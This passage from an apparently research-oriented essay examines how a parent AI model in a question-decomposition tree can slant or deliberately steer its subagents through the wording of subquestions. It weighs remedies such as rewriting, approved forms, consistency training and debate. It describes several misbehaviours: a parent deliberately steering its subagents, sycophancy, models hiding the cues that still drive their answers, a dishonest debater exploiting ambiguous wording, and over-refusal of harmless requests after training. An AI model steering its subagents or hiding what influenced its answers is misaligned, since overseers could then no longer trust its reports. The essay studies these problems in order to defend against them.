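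Information theory describes what such a rewriter can and can't do. Let B be the parent's belief, D the draft question and R the rewritten one. If B affects R only through D, then

I(B; R) ≤ I(B; D),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The rewritten question can't reveal more about the parent's belief than the draft did, and a good rewriter makes it reveal less. But the same inequality holds if B stands for the bridge that the council meant. If the draft asks about the Mill Lane railway bridge, the rewriter has nothing from which to recover the road bridge. It couldn't correct GPT-5's question about the song "The Night We Met" either. A rewriter with its own knowledge of the subject might do better, but a copy of the parent probably has the same gaps.

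As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of a blind rewriter in a decomposition tree. The closest evidence comes from Christian and Mazor's experiments, in which models sent prompts to fresh copies of themselves. When the researchers removed race and gender from the prompt, the copy's decision could not depend on them. The models were less thorough when they did the editing. Not counting pronouns, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned the person's race in 7% to 8% of its prompts and their gender in 10% to 16%. The models also sometimes left out the question itself, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation. The comparison is loose because these models knew what they were supposed to hide, and a blind rewriter would not.

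Rewriting each subquestion takes an extra call and may lose details the child needs. It can also discard knowledge the parent has good reason to pass on. If the parent has read an inspection report that proves the repair failed, a child given a neutral question has to establish the failure again, perhaps without the report.

If the rewriter turns equivalent wordings into the same question, a parent can't steer the answer by choosing among them. This requires the developer to run the rewriter outside the parent's control. The parent can still steer through whatever survives rewriting, such as a list of possible causes that leaves out the right one.

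### Showing the child the original question

A child that also sees the original question can notice when its subquestion doesn't fit it. For example, the executor that GPT-5 told to look for a film called *The Calamity Club* might have dropped the word "film" if it had seen the user's request. In a deep tree, the child would need the question from the top, because its parent's question may already contain the mistake.

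This gives up part of the isolation. In the 2023 experiment, a suggested wrong answer did much less damage when separate copies answered the subquestions. Copies that could read the suggestion would probably lose some of that advantage.

Giving the child a clean version alongside the original doesn't remove the original's influence. Christian and Mazor showed models a decision about a person, followed by the same text without race or gender, and told them to consider only the second version. They then compared each model's answers with those it gave when it saw only the clean text. On a log-odds scale, GPT-4.1's answers were 3.85 away when it saw only the full text and 7.25 away when it saw both. For Qwen2.5-7B, the distance rose from 1.34 to 3.81. Showing both versions did remove the measurable preference for particular groups, but it moved individual decisions further from those based on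 the clean text alone.

A separate checker might get most of the benefit. It would see both the original question and the subquestion, and judge only whether the subquestion asks about the right thing. The child that answers would still see only the subquestion. This requires another call, and it can catch a parent that words subquestions to serve its own aim if the checker reports to someone other than that parent. But the checker can't resolve an ambiguity in the original question, such as a list of titles that aren't identified as books.

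### Restricting parents to approved questions

A parent that must choose from a list of approved question forms can do little to slant its wording. Reviewers can test a form such as "Did [repair] hold or fail, and why?" once and reuse it thousands of times, much as the million-step puzzle solver used one template for every move. With 200 forms, the choice of form conveys at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and whatever the parent writes in the blanks adds to that.

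With approved forms, the parent can't ask questions that nobody foresaw. If the forms cover only piers and decks, it can't ask about a bearing. It also can't follow up an odd finding or add an explanation that only this case needs. Low-bandwidth oversight has a similar drawback. The parent can still enter the wrong bridge in a form's blanks, and a mistake in the form itself affects every question that uses it. Approved forms therefore suit routine work in which developers know in advance what the parent will need to ask.

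### Training models to answer alike across phrasings

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way whether or not its prompt contains a cue that shouldn't matter. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, 2025) paired each multiple-choice question with a copy in which the user favoured a wrong answer. One method trains the model to give the copy the same reply it gave the plain question. The other trains the model's internal activations on the copy to match those on the plain question.

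Gemma 3 27B avoided the suggested answer 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after training on replies and 80.1% after training on activations. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 86.0%, 89.2% and 86.7%. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose by one or two points for Gemma 3 27B and fell by 1.2 to 2.5 points for Gemini.

Irpan and colleagues warn that a model may learn to ignore too much. They saw a related problem when they trained Gemini on replies meant to help it resist disguised harmful requests. On one set of harmless requests that looked harmful, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%, although they expected a better mix of training examples to fix this. A child that had learned to ignore incidental wording might likewise overlook "north" in a question about the north pier.

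Training on replies can also hide the influence that remains. The model's reply to the plain question never mentions the user's suggestion, so training on that reply teaches the model not to mention it. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that when the suggestion still changed the answer, models trained this way mentioned it much less often. Anyone reading the child's reasoning would then be less likely to notice that the wording had decided the answer.

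Their alternative compares only how often the model gives the suggested answer. For each question, it samples many replies with and without the cue. Let p be the share that give the suggested answer when the cue is present, and p₀ the share when it is absent. Each reply to the prompt with the cue then earns

reward = −(p − p₀)(T − p),

where T is 1 if the reply gives the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. If p is 40% and p₀ is 5%, a reply that follows the cue earns −0.21 and one that doesn't earns +0.14. The rewards shrink to zero as the two rates converge. The rest of the reply doesn't affect the reward, so the model remains free to say that it noticed the cue.

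Imran and colleagues trained two small open-weight models on one kind of cue and tested them on five others. The two methods, training on replies and rate matching, helped Llama 3.1 8B about equally on the new cues. For gpt-oss-20b, only rate matching reduced the average effect, because training on replies made the model much more susceptible to the one cue that involved an earlier turn of conversation. Rate matching did not significantly reduce how often either model mentioned any of the new cues, though gpt-oss-20b mentioned the trained cue less. Rate matching needed only 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for training on replies, but it sampled 256 replies to each question.

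Both methods depend on good answers to the plain questions. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) first made models sycophantic, so that the models confirmed users' wrong arithmetic, and then applied consistency training. Training on activations raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average. Training on replies raised it by 10.0, but that result varied too much to be conclusive. The models were often sycophantic even without the cue, so training for consistency reinforced the sycophancy. In a comparison across consistency methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama models without assistant training and hardly changed in those with it.

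Most of this work concerns explicit suggestions, which are less subtle than the wording of a typical subquestion. *Position* (2026) treats sycophancy and inconsistency between paraphrases as the same kind of failure and proposes similar training for both. Extending this training to presuppositions would be harder, because a developer would have to decide which differences in wording the child should ignore. A question about "the bridge" and one about "the railway bridge" should sometimes get different answers.

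Even when training succeeds in making a child's answers consistent across wordings, it has two drawbacks for a decomposition tree. The child stops benefiting from a parent's correct hints. The parent also loses a warning of possible errors. When two wordings get different answers, the parent has reason to look again, but a child trained to be consistent may give the same wrong answer to both.

Consistency training is nevertheless the most promising of these remedies against steering, because it can work without anyone recognising a loaded question. In the earlier invented example, the chance that a majority would report damage rose from 50% to 85% when the answers of 25 children were slanted by ten points. If training shrank the slant to two points, that chance would rise only to about 58%. A parent could still try to steer its children with wordings unlike those in the training data.

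### Letting an opponent contest the wording

In AI safety research, debate is a method in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. A debater often supports a claim with subclaims, and the opponent chooses which one to dispute. Writing the subclaims gives the debater much the same control over wording as a parent has in a tree.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup*, describe work at OpenAI on ways for people to get correct answers from experts in fields they don't know. One problem was that a dishonest debater can exploit ambiguous words. Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are four. The debater argues that there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent attacks the first subclaim, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5, and if the opponent attacks the second, 5 and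 7. Each subclaim is true if "between" includes the endpoints, but together they count 5 twice. The opponent could ask for a definition here, but a long argument contains too many ambiguous words to define them all in advance.

Their remedy is cross-examination. The opponent can question a copy of the debater from an earlier point in the debate and quote its answer to the judge. That copy doesn't know which subclaim the opponent will attack, so it can't tailor its definition to the attack. The rules also let debaters argue about which answer is better given everything in the round, so a debater can object that a statement is misleading even if it is literally true.

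The same idea could apply to the bridge example. The parent might ask a child whether the repair "failed", accept a yes that refers to a hairline crack, and then report that the pier is unsafe. An opponent could restore a copy of the parent from before the child replied and ask it what "failed" meant. If the copy answers that the pier could no longer carry its load, the child's yes doesn't support the report.

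*Prover-estimator debate*, a scheme from 2025, addresses a different weakness, which is that a dishonest debater may give an argument too long and complicated for either side to find the flaw. One model, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. The estimator can doubt a subclaim without identifying exactly what is wrong with it, which might help when a subclaim is subtly loaded. But the scheme assumes that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion, and that human judgments at the bottom of the tree are reliable enough. Both assumptions could fail if wording shifts many of those judgments in the same direction.

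Debate is the most direct remedy for deliberate steering, because the opponent gains from exposing it. It requires at least one additional capable model and a judge who can settle disputes about wording. It helps less with honest errors when the opponent is a copy of the parent, because both may hold the same false belief, and then neither will contest it. Nobody seems to have measured how well either scheme corrects loaded subquestions.

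The table compares the remedies.

| Remedy | Main cost | Against honest error | Against steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing presuppositions | More questions, which children must answer in order | Catches some false premises, with small measured gains | Weak, and only if the parent doesn't run it |
| Premise check by the child | Many objections to true premises | Useful where the child can verify the premise | Weak unless someone else sees the objections |
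| Considering the opposite wording | Longer answers; some models overcorrect | Reduces the pull of the parent's opinion | Helps if the developer builds it into the child |
| Blind rewriting | An extra call; lost detail | Removes slant but not a wrong entity | Blocks fine word choice but not slanted content |
| Showing the original question | Less isolation | Exposes a wrong entity | Helps if a separate checker reports elsewhere |
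| Approved question forms | No unforeseen questions | Good for routine work, except in the blanks | Strong limit on wording, but not on the choice of question |
| Consistency training | Lost hints and warnings; may reinforce bad habits | Reduces the effect of cues like those in training | Reduces it without the parent's cooperation |
| Cross-examination and debate | An opponent and a judge | Weak if both sides share the error | Strong in principle, but untested in trees |
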